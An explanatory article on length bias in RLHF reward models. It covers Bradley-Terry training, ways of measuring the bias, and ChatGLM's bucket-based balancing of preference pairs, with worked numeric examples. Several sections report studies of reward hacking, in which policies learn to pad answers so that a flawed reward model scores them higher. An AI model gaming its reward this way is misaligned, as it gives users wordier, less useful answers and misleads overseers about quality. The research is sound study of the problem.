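# Length bias in reward models and ChatGLM's bucket-based length balancing

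## What is length bias in a reward model?

Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score a longer answer higher than its quality warrants. A reward model is a language model retrained to read a prompt and an answer and output one number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use the reward to train chatbots, so if extra words raise it, the chatbots become wordier. Researchers had reported since at least 2020 that answers grow longer under this kind of training, but they mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the effect to the reward models instead. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, the developers of the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM, tried to reduce the bias by balancing the comparisons from which the reward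 model learns.

### The three stages of RLHF

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a language model to match human preferences. RLHF begins with a pre-trained model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model on good example answers, usually written by people. The resulting SFT model follows instructions, though not always helpfully or safely.

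The second stage produces the reward model. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers collect people's choices. At Zhipu, annotators saw a prompt with two answers and picked the better one overall, considering helpfulness and safety. The team gathered 221,866 comparisons, with answers averaging 268 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred.

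To turn these labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that one answer beats another to the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

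$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the winner's reward is 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it is 2 points lower, the loss climbs to 2.13.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the 5s cancel. Comparisons therefore identify the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). This matters a good deal for how one measures length bias.

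In the third stage developers train the policy, the language model that is to earn high reward. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. Since the reward model is only an approximation, they don't let the policy chase its scores without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, so that the policy in fact maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

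where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the policy and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ its probability under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The constant $\beta$ sets its strength. One can write down the policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty:

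$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal policy takes the SFT model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Three algorithms for this stage appear often in the literature on length. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, an update shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well, and the cycle repeats with fresh answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also uses fresh answers, but it draws several for each prompt (four in the experiments of Lamparth and colleagues) and uses each answer's reward relative to the rest of its group. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It still has an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$,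 which training increases for winning answers relative to losing ones.

### A padded answer

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. One answer is "100 °C, or 212 °F." Another gives the same two figures in a full sentence, but adds praise for the question, a remark that water is among the most important substances on Earth, and an offer of further help. Both are correct, and the additions aren't useful. Suppose a reward model scores the short answer 1.1 and the padded one 1.9 (invented numbers). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 0.8 means the model predicts that annotators would choose the padded answer 69% of the time.

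Policy training can amplify such a gap. With $\beta = 0.2$, also an invented value, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the padded answer against the short one by $e^{0.8/0.2}$, or about 55. If the SFT model gave one padded answer for every 55 short ones, the ideal policy would give the two about equally often.

This kind of failure is generally called reward hacking. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), following earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward. Here the proxy is the reward model's score, and the true reward is the answer's actual value to the user. Length bias is a flaw in the proxy, and it leads to reward hacking when training exploits it.

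### When length is part of quality

A short answer to the boiling-point question is complete, but many requests need a longer one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief and vague one, that thorough explanations run longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail. The true correlation between length and human preference may therefore not be zero. Singhal and colleagues likewise allow that optimising for length may be legitimate where it brings more information.

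A reward model can also favour shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgements of harmlessness alone, its scores fell as answers grew longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. This is to be expected, since refusals are often both harmless and short.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) defines length bias as high scores for long responses "regardless of the actual helpfulness", so a correlation between reward and length doesn't prove a bias. A test also has to establish how helpful the responses are. Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems, where one can check an answer and then pad it without making it wrong. For each problem, they used a language model to generate a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They then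 counted how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model without length bias should succeed equally often with the concise and the padded version.

None of the five reward models passed. An older one did far better when the correct answer was padded, which is the classic length bias. Several newer ones did worse with the padding, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for verbosity when they curated the training data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it covers only tasks with checkable answers. For an essay or advice, there is no equally clean way to add words while holding quality fixed.

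### Annotators, reward model, policy and judge

People use "length bias" loosely for several things that need separate evidence. A lean towards long answers can enter at four places.

Annotators may themselves have a length bias. Hou and colleagues report that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured responses. They treat this preference as a bias in the data that can lead the reward model to neglect content.

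A reward model may favor longer answers, whether it learned that preference from the annotators or exaggerated theirs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early study, plots the lengths of 4,000 answers from an SFT model against their scores from a reward model trained on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The scores rise with length.

Length bias also appears in the trained policy, whose answers get longer. Singhal and colleagues compared average answer lengths before and after training on three datasets: WebGPT, long-form answers to general questions with human labels; Stack, technical answers with labels derived from upvotes; and RLCD, synthetic dialogues in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answer as instructed.

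| Dataset | SFT model (tokens) | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

DPO also lengthened the answers, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. But longer answers don't prove that the reward is biased, because some of the added length may be an improvement if the SFT model was too terse.

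Finally, length bias may affect LLM judges, language models that researchers use in place of people to compare or grade answers. Singhal and colleagues used these simulated annotators to decide whether PPO had improved the policy, and warned that their votes may also favour longer answers. This bias is hard to detect from scores alone. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, the judges' sycophancy scores rose slightly with length over 1,200 responses (a correlation of +0.178). Either the judges give longer responses higher scores because of their length, or flattery takes more words, and the audit could not separate these explanations.

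Balancing the training data may correct a reward model, but it won't correct a judge that favours the wordier of two policies. If the judge shares the reward model's bias, a policy that has only learned to pad its responses will look better.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer is labeled as better. A share of 50% means no lean toward longer or shorter answers. Singhal and colleagues found 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The measure describes the data when applied to labels, but it can also be applied to a reward model's choices. With more than two candidates, the chance level is no longer 50%. For 5,000 prompts with five answers each, *PIKA* (2025) reports that the reward model ranked the longest answer first on only 30.8% of prompts, and concludes that length was not the dominant factor. That seems fair,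 but a random pick would land on the longest answer 20% of the time, so there is still some lean toward length.

A second measure is the pooled correlation between reward and length, computed over all answers to all prompts together. It ranges from −1 to +1, and *PIKA* reports 0.31 for the same data.

The within-prompt correlation instead measures how length and reward correlate among several answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and got 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model favors longer answers very strongly, even though the labels favor them only slightly (the 55.7% above).

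Pooled and within-prompt correlations can differ even in sign. Take two prompts with three answers each (the numbers are again invented):

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A: a factual question | 20, 40, 60 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 |
| B: a request for an essay | 220, 240, 260 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 |

For each prompt, the longer answer always scores lower, so the within-prompt correlation between length and score is −1. When all six answers are pooled, the correlation is +0.95, because the essays are both longer and higher-scoring than the factual answers. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in ordinary data. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) gives an example from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Answers that users post later in a session seem more likely to be accepted, but when sessions of equal length are compared, later answers are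 less likely to be accepted.

Adding 4 to all three rewards of prompt A changes no preferences and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss the same, but it changes the pooled correlation from +0.95 to −1. The pooled correlation therefore partly reflects differences in reward level between prompts, which the comparisons never determined. In practice, Hou and colleagues saw large differences in reward both between tasks and between prompts of the same task.

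The within-prompt correlation is a better guide to the effects of training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. So does best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The ideal policy under the KL penalty also depends only on reward gaps within a prompt. Fein and colleagues computed both correlations for five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 general-purpose prompts. In absolute value, the pooled correlation averaged 0.316 and the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10. The within-prompt values ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, far below what Singhal and colleagues measured in 2023, but the comparison is rough because the prompts and sampled answers were different.

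## How does a reward model learn to favour longer answers?

A reward model acquires length bias from its preference pairs, through the same Bradley-Terry loss that teaches it everything else. The process is easiest to follow if one splits the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,\ell(y)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length in tokens, $w$ is a weight that training adjusts, and $q(x,y)$ stands for everything else the model has learned about good answers. If $w$ is positive, extra tokens raise the reward whatever they contain.

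Real reward models have no separate token counter. They usually compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in their last hidden layer. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on that layer, and in four of their five reward models the classifier distinguished padded answers from concise ones almost perfectly. Something close to length is therefore available to the weighted sum, and training only has to set the weight it gets.

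### The pull on the length weight

Take one preference pair. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the winner's length minus the loser's, and $\Delta q$ the same difference for $q$. Let $p = \sigma(\Delta q + w\,\Delta\ell)$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's actual choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta q + w\,\Delta\ell)\big] = -(1-p)\,\Delta\ell$$

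Training moves $w$ against the derivative, so each pair shifts $w$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,\Delta\ell$. $w$ rises if the longer answer won and falls if the shorter one won. The factor $1-p$ gives more influence to pairs that the model predicts badly.

Early in training, all rewards are close together, so $p$ is about ½ for every pair. The average shift is then proportional to the average of $\Delta\ell$, so $w$ rises whenever the preferred answers are longer on average, even if no annotator cares about length.

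Suppose that the two answers in every pair differ by 100 tokens, that the longer one wins 60% of the time, and that the model has nothing else to go on. Out of 100 pairs, 60 push $w$ up with a force of 0.5 × 100 each and 40 push it down with the same force, so $w$ grows. As it grows, the model predicts the longer winners better and their influence shrinks, while the shorter winners become more surprising and their influence increases. The two sides balance when the model gives the longer answer a 60% chance, because 60 × 0.4 equals 40 × 0.6. Solving $\sigma(100w) = 0.6$ gives

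$$w = \frac{\ln(0.6/0.4)}{100} = \frac{\ln 1.5}{100} \approx 0.004 \text{ per token}$$

For pairs like these, the model is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 60% and the annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time. The weight depends on the length gap as well as the win rate. If the answers had differed by only 50 tokens, the same 60% would have produced a weight twice as large.

### Beyond the lengths in the data

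A policy can write answers unlike any the annotators saw. If an answer is 300 tokens longer than an otherwise equal rival, the length term adds about 1.2 to its reward, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a predicted preference of about 77%. Nobody in the example compared answers 300 tokens apart, so the 77% is purely an extrapolation from the fit at 100 tokens. A policy can exploit this extrapolation. With the $\beta$ of 0.2 from the boiling-point example, a reward gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 400.

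There is some evidence that annotators don't behave like the line. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how far people and LLM judges agree on multilingual data, plots how often the longer answer wins against the difference in length. For LLM judges the share stayed around 0.6 at gaps anywhere from 40 to 100 words, and beyond 100 words the lean towards length got weaker. No single weight can reproduce this. A 60% win rate implies about 0.010 per word at a gap of 40 words and 0.004 at a gap of 100, and either value would overstate the appeal of a much longer answer. (The study's own guess is that its longest answers may have contained gibberish, so the drop may not carry over to better models.)

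A neural network can also learn a curve instead of a line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* used a small auxiliary network to estimate how a reward model's score depended on length. The score rose almost linearly for short answers, rose more slowly for medium ones, and varied erratically for long ones. So 77% is probably too high if the answers are already long. I don't find the erratic scores very reassuring, though, because policy training reinforces whichever answers happen to score well.

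The policies that Singhal and colleagues trained produced longer answers than were typical in the preference data. Answers in the RLCD pairs averaged 45 tokens, and the PPO policy's answers averaged 94. On WebGPT, the averages were 169 and 230.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Longer answers can win 60% of comparisons even if annotators don't prefer length itself. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, only the longer answer is complete, and annotators always choose it. In the other 80, the answers are equally good and annotators choose at random. The longer answer then wins 20 + 40 = 60 times. A reward model that can recognise completeness will attribute the 20 consistent wins to it and leave $w$ at zero. Otherwise, the model will learn a bonus of 0.004 per token and apply it to padding as well.

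If the model's predicted probability for a pair already matches how often annotators would choose each answer, the upward and downward gradient shifts to the length weight $w$ cancel. The weight grows from preferences that the model has not yet explained through better features, such as completeness or accuracy. These features are much harder to detect than length, so many preferences are still unexplained early in training.

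This helps explain why the WebGPT reward model's scores tracked length so closely when the labels favoured longer answers only slightly. The correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes along with length, not how large $w$ is, so a model that had learned only a tiny length bonus would show a correlation of 1. The WebGPT reward model had learned little else. It agreed with held-out labels 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than the rule of always picking the longer answer. On Stack, where the correlation was 0.55, the reward model reached 70% against 59.6% for the length rule. RLCD fits this explanation less well, because its reward model reached 80% against 63.1% but the correlation was still 0.67.

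### How much of PPO's gain came from length

If the learned reward depends largely on length, a policy should be able to raise its reward just by writing more. Singhal and colleagues tested this by grouping answers into 20-token length bands and comparing the average reward in each band before and after PPO. Better content would raise the averages within bands, while added length alone would move answers into higher-scoring bands without changing those averages.

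| Dataset | Total reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The WebGPT result is somewhat fragile, because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few bands contained answers from both models. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a KL penalty three times as strong. The shares became 15%, 57% and 19%, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD. Stack's share is probably higher partly because its SFT answers were already close to the maximum length.

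In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on length and peaked at a chosen target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. They ran PPO with this reward and had LLM judges compare the resulting policies with the SFT model. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model, and ordinary PPO won 58%. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

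The judges' own bias towards longer answers may partly explain the length-only policy's wins, but it can't fully explain them. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, whereas the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. They suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so a policy rewarded for length has to become more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

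The experiment shows that the reward model added little beyond length that these judges could detect, though people might have noticed more. It doesn't prove that the learned reward depended only on length, because two rewards can produce equal win rates for different reasons.

### Which pairs teach the bias

Length bias persisted on RLCD even after Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by length, so they looked at how the reward model learned from individual pairs. They trained it for five epochs (passes through the data) and measured its confidence on each pair as the reward of the annotators' choice minus the reward of the other answer. They averaged this confidence over all epochs except the first, which was noisy.

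Most pairs had a confidence close to zero, so the reward model had learned hardly anything from them. The team then grouped pairs by confidence and found that the share in which the longer answer was preferred rose steadily with confidence. The longer answer had usually won in pairs the model got confidently right and lost in pairs it got confidently wrong. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, the dataset on which length explained nearly all of PPO's gain.

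This pattern alone doesn't show which pairs caused the bias. Any reward that depends heavily on length will be confident about pairs with a long winner and wrong about pairs with a short one, whichever pairs caused that dependence. Retraining on part of the data is a better test. Singhal and colleagues suspected a small set of easy pairs, so they trained new reward models on roughly half the data, keeping the pairs with low confidence. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell on all three. When they instead removed the low-confidence middle of the RLCD data, training on the remaining pairs produced the same length pattern as before.

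On Stack, then, much of the length bias came from the easy pairs. On the other two datasets, the length signal seems to be spread so widely that a reward model can learn it from almost any large subset, so deleting a few bad examples won't help much. Singhal and colleagues interpret strong length bias as a symptom of reward models that can't learn clear features from most of their training data. This agrees with the gradient argument, in which a reward model relies on length when it lacks better features.

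There is only weak evidence that a bigger model extracts better features. In the same paper, increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly.

### Do annotators prefer length?

In ordinary preference data, people choose the longer answer somewhat more often than not. *Bias Fitting* reports that in Anthropic's HH data, a public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs, shorter in 40% and the same length in 2%. The 58% is close to the 60% used in the worked example.

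When the extra length has no purpose, however, reward models favour longer answers more often than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used 100 one-sentence questions that users had asked chatbots. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it longer while changing nothing else. A second rewrite shortened it again, so that both versions being compared were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, whereas four reward models gave it the higher score 60.1% of the time.

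Together, the two results suggest that people often choose long answers for their content and tend to dislike padding when they see it beside a shorter version of the same answer. However, agreement among the judges was 71.9%, the lowest for any of the five features tested, even after the researchers excluded ties and fully split votes.

The reward models' 60.1% is harder to explain. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same correlation between length and human choice as in the padded pairs, so the labels apparently had no strong lean towards length for the models to copy. The researchers suspect that reward models amplify subtle patterns in the data. The models may instead have responded to something that came with the length. When only one answer in a sampled pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the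 figure was 54.4%. The paper's example of a lengthened answer replaces "reduces stress" with a phrase about cortisol levels, which adds jargon as well as words.

Developers also use LLM judges to label preference pairs, so the judges' length bias matters too. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's choices with people's choices in the HH data. The models' choices matched people's more often when people had chosen the longer answer. On the paper's index of the difference between human and model preferences for length, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. *PARIKSHA*, by contrast, found that people favoured longer answers slightly more than LLM judges did. The datasets and languages differ, so there may be no general answer to whether people or LLM judges are more biased.

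Weaker judges seem to be more susceptible to length bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters favoured answers lengthened by copy and paste much more than the 70-billion-parameter version did. Stronger judges can show the bias too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding any facts. Three LLM judges favoured the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means indifference. They did so even though they could recognise useful length, picking a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time.

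### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Lamparth and colleagues trace the link between reward and length to early RLHF work on language models, in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise text from human feedback in 2020. Singhal and colleagues measured correlations between reward and length in 2023 using 7-billion-parameter Llama models, but results for newer reward models are more mixed.

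Ordinary training still produces the bias. In 2025 *Bias Fitting* trained a standard reward model from Qwen2.5-7B on the HH data. The model agreed with the annotators on 80% of pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 59% of pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 64% of pairs of unequal length, while the annotators did so in 59%. Some exaggeration is expected because the model always picks the answer with the higher score, so if it gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred, it will pick that answer every time. A version with 1.5 billion parameters had nearly identical accuracies, so size made no visible difference in this range.

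Reward models built on curated data behave differently. In the 2025 data from *PIKA*, the reward model's top-ranked answers were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The maths test by Fein and colleagues compares models more directly. The table shows each model's accuracy when the correct answer is concise and when it is padded, and its within-prompt correlations between reward and length.

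| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Correlation, general prompts | Correlation, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 | −0.024 |

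DeBERTa clearly used length as a proxy for quality. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance when the answers were concise, so its 83.7% accuracy with padded answers reflects the padding.

The gradient can explain a preference for either longer or shorter answers. If the longer answer wins only 40% of pairs with a 100-token gap after curation, the fitted weight is −0.004 per token instead of +0.004. But a single negative weight doesn't describe the newer models either, because three of the four still have a slightly positive correlation on general prompts. The effect of length on their scores depends on the type of prompt and on what the extra words contain.

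Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer should meet, but rubrics can also favour longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of those criteria, while criteria for leaving something out showed no such link with length.

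## How does ChatGLM's bucket-based length balancing work?

Bucket-based length balancing changes the preference data before a reward model trains on it, and leaves the loss and the network unchanged. It groups the preference pairs by the difference in length between their two answers, then balances each group so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses. Hou and colleagues describe the method in a few sentences and give no figures for it, but simple arithmetic shows most of its effects and limits.

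### The ChatGLM preference data

The 221,866 comparisons came from dialogues that averaged 2.4 turns, and the work focused on Chinese. A typical comparison had 314 tokens of earlier conversation, a 104-token prompt and two answers that averaged 267.7 tokens. Hou and colleagues based the prompts on practical uses and made sure that every category of request had enough of them. A classifier then selected clear prompts that a model could answer, which excluded requests such as one for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Various chat models wrote the answers, because the reward model would have to score answers of many kinds.

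The annotators' criteria required a helpful answer to meet every requirement in the prompt, give accurate and valuable information, and be logically consistent. Grammatical errors and stray mixtures of Chinese and English counted against it. A safe answer had no harmful or toxic content and nothing likely to provoke controversy. The team removed ties and circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

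These criteria don't mention length, but an answer that meets every requirement of a complicated prompt usually needs more words, so some of the preference for longer answers in the ChatGLM data is probably legitimate.

Zhipu initialized the reward model from ChatGLM-SFT, its supervised fine-tuned model, and trained it with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Zhipu built versions with 6 billion and 32 billion parameters.

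### The three steps

The method starts by computing the length difference for every preference pair:

$$d = \big|\,\text{tokens}(y_w) - \text{tokens}(y_l)\,\big|$$

Because $d$ is the absolute difference in length, it is 60 whether the winner has 310 tokens and the loser 250, or the reverse. Both pairs therefore go in the same bucket, where they can offset each other.

Next, pairs with similar values of $d$ go into the same bucket. One bucket might hold all the pairs whose answers differ by 50 to 59 tokens.

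Finally, developers balance each bucket so that the better answer is longer as often as it is shorter. The simplest way is to discard surplus pairs at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in three buckets (the numbers are invented). The longer answer wins slightly more often than it loses when the length gap is small, and much more often when the gap is large. The table shows the longer answer's wins and losses before balancing, after balancing each bucket, and after a cruder procedure that balances only the total.

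| Length gap | Original | Balanced by bucket | Only the total balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 160 / 140 | 140 / 140 | 96 / 140 |
| Medium | 240 / 160 | 160 / 160 | 144 / 160 |
| Large | 225 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 135 / 75 |
| All pairs | 625 / 375 | 375 / 375 | 375 / 375 |

Both procedures discard 250 pairs and keep 750, and both leave the longer answer winning exactly half of the pairs overall. But the cruder procedure removes 40% of the longer answer's wins from every bucket, regardless of how lopsided the bucket was, so the longer answer still wins about 64% of the large-gap pairs and now only 41% of the small-gap pairs.

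These two errors don't cancel out in training, because a pair's influence on the length weight grows with its length gap. If the typical gaps are 20, 80 and 200 tokens and the model can use only length, the original pairs produce a length bonus of about 0.0054 per token. Balancing only the total reduces this to about 0.0019, which leaves roughly a third of the bias. Balancing by bucket reduces it to zero if every pair in a bucket has the same gap.

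Developers also use methods without buckets. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models to help select data for DPO. They divided the pairs into those where the winner was at least as long as the loser and those where it was shorter, then sampled from the two groups in proportions that depend on a temperature setting. At very high temperatures, the two groups contribute equally. At a temperature of 1, the formula would reduce a 62.5% share of longer winners only to 56%. Even an equal split ignores the size of the length gap, which is the weakness in the table's last column. Zhang and colleagues also added a length term to the loss.

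### How wide should the buckets be?

Hou and colleagues remark that finer buckets reduce length bias more effectively. The reason is that equal counts don't imply equal lengths. Take a wide bucket for gaps between 60 and 150 tokens, with 50 wins and 50 losses for the longer answer. Suppose that when the longer answer wins, it is 150 tokens longer, and that when the shorter answer wins, it is 60 tokens shorter. The average signed gap (the winner's length minus the loser's) is then

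$$\frac{50 \times 150 - 50 \times 60}{100} = 45 \text{ tokens}$$

The longer and shorter responses win equally often in the bucket, but the winners are still 45 tokens longer on average. Early in training, the gradient on the length weight is proportional to this average, so the model still learns to reward length.

The example is a worst case. In a bucket with equal counts, the average signed gap is half the difference between the average gap when the longer answer wins and the average gap when it loses. It therefore can't be more than half the bucket's width, which is 45 tokens for a bucket 90 tokens wide and 5 tokens for one 10 tokens wide.

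A top bucket for "all gaps above 300 tokens" would have no such limit and would hold the pairs that most influence the length weight, so a careful implementation has to split the bucket or discard the most extreme pairs.

Narrow buckets lose a larger share of their data to balancing because they hold few pairs. Suppose annotators don't care about length, so the longer answer wins each comparison with probability one half. In a bucket of 100 pairs, chance produces an average surplus of about 8 pairs on one side, which balancing discards. In a bucket of 10 pairs, the average surplus is about 2.5, or a quarter of the data, and a bucket with one pair always loses it.

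ChatGLM's dataset is large enough that this drawback is minor for common length gaps. If its 221,866 pairs were spread evenly over gaps of 0 to 499 tokens, a bucket 10 tokens wide would hold about 4,400 pairs, and one a single token wide about 440. Real gaps aren't spread evenly, and pairs are probably scarcest at the largest gaps. If a bucket there held only five pairs and the longer answer won all of them, balancing would discard the whole bucket.

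Developers could copy pairs from the rarer side instead of discarding the surplus. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this would add 250 copies. But each of the 75 large-gap pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred would appear three times, and the reward model might memorise them. Copying also can't balance a bucket in which one side is empty. Alternatively, developers could keep every pair once and give the rarer side more weight in the loss, which has much the same effect as copying.

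### What exact balance guarantees

Suppose the balance is exact at every length difference, down to a single token. For every pair in which the winner is 200 tokens longer, there is another in which the winner is 200 tokens shorter. A rule that uses only the length difference will then predict the labels no better than chance.

A length bonus on its own can't reduce the loss on such data either. With a bonus of 0.004 per token, a gap of 200 tokens adds 0.8 to the longer answer's reward. The loss is then 0.37 on the pair that the longer answer won and 1.17 on its counterpart, for a total of 1.54. Without the bonus, the loss is 0.69 on each pair, or 1.39 in total.

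The guarantee covers only the gap between two lengths, not the lengths themselves. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens beats one of 50, and an answer of 800 tokens beats one of 850. Both pairs have a gap of 50 tokens, so they offset each other in the same bucket. Yet a reward that rises with length up to 400 tokens and then falls would predict both labels correctly. A neural network can learn such a curve, and bucket-based length balancing won't prevent it. This matters most for short answers, where the curve still rewards every additional word.

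### Length combined with the type of question

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn to reward length differently for each type of question. For example, suppose a bucket holds 100 pairs about simple facts and 100 pairs of essays, all with a length gap of 100 tokens (the numbers are again invented). If the longer answer wins 20 of the factual pairs and 80 of the essay pairs, it wins 100 of the 200 overall, so the bucket is already balanced. But a model that can tell the two types apart will learn a bonus of about 0.014 per token for essays and an equal deduction for factual answers.

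Much of this may be correct, since essays often benefit from more material. But if annotators preferred longer essays just for their length, balancing would not remove that bias. Developers could balance each bucket separately for each type of question, though this would divide the buckets into much smaller groups. Zhipu could have done this with its existing taxonomy of the intentions behind prompts, but Hou and colleagues don't report doing so.

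*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes a general problem with balancing, using text classification as the example. In its toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases without learning what "not" means, and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing phrases as well as words would prevent this, but it would also leave nothing to learn in the toy dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the misleading patterns and still leave enough useful signal.

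They accept that balancing can remove some misleading correlations and help models generalise. Length seems a better candidate for balancing than most features because developers can measure it exactly as a single number. Their objection applies more strongly to balancing length, question type, formatting and tone at once.

### Lists, jargon and other company

Longer answers also tend to differ from shorter ones in other ways, and may have more lists, headings, examples or technical terms. Balancing removes the link between length and winning, but not the link between any of these features and winning. In a bucket where the longer answer wins exactly half of the pairs, an answer with a list can still beat one without a list about 65% of the time, as it did in the sample Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. A reward model trained on that bucket may learn to reward lists, and a policy that adds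 lists will often write longer answers.

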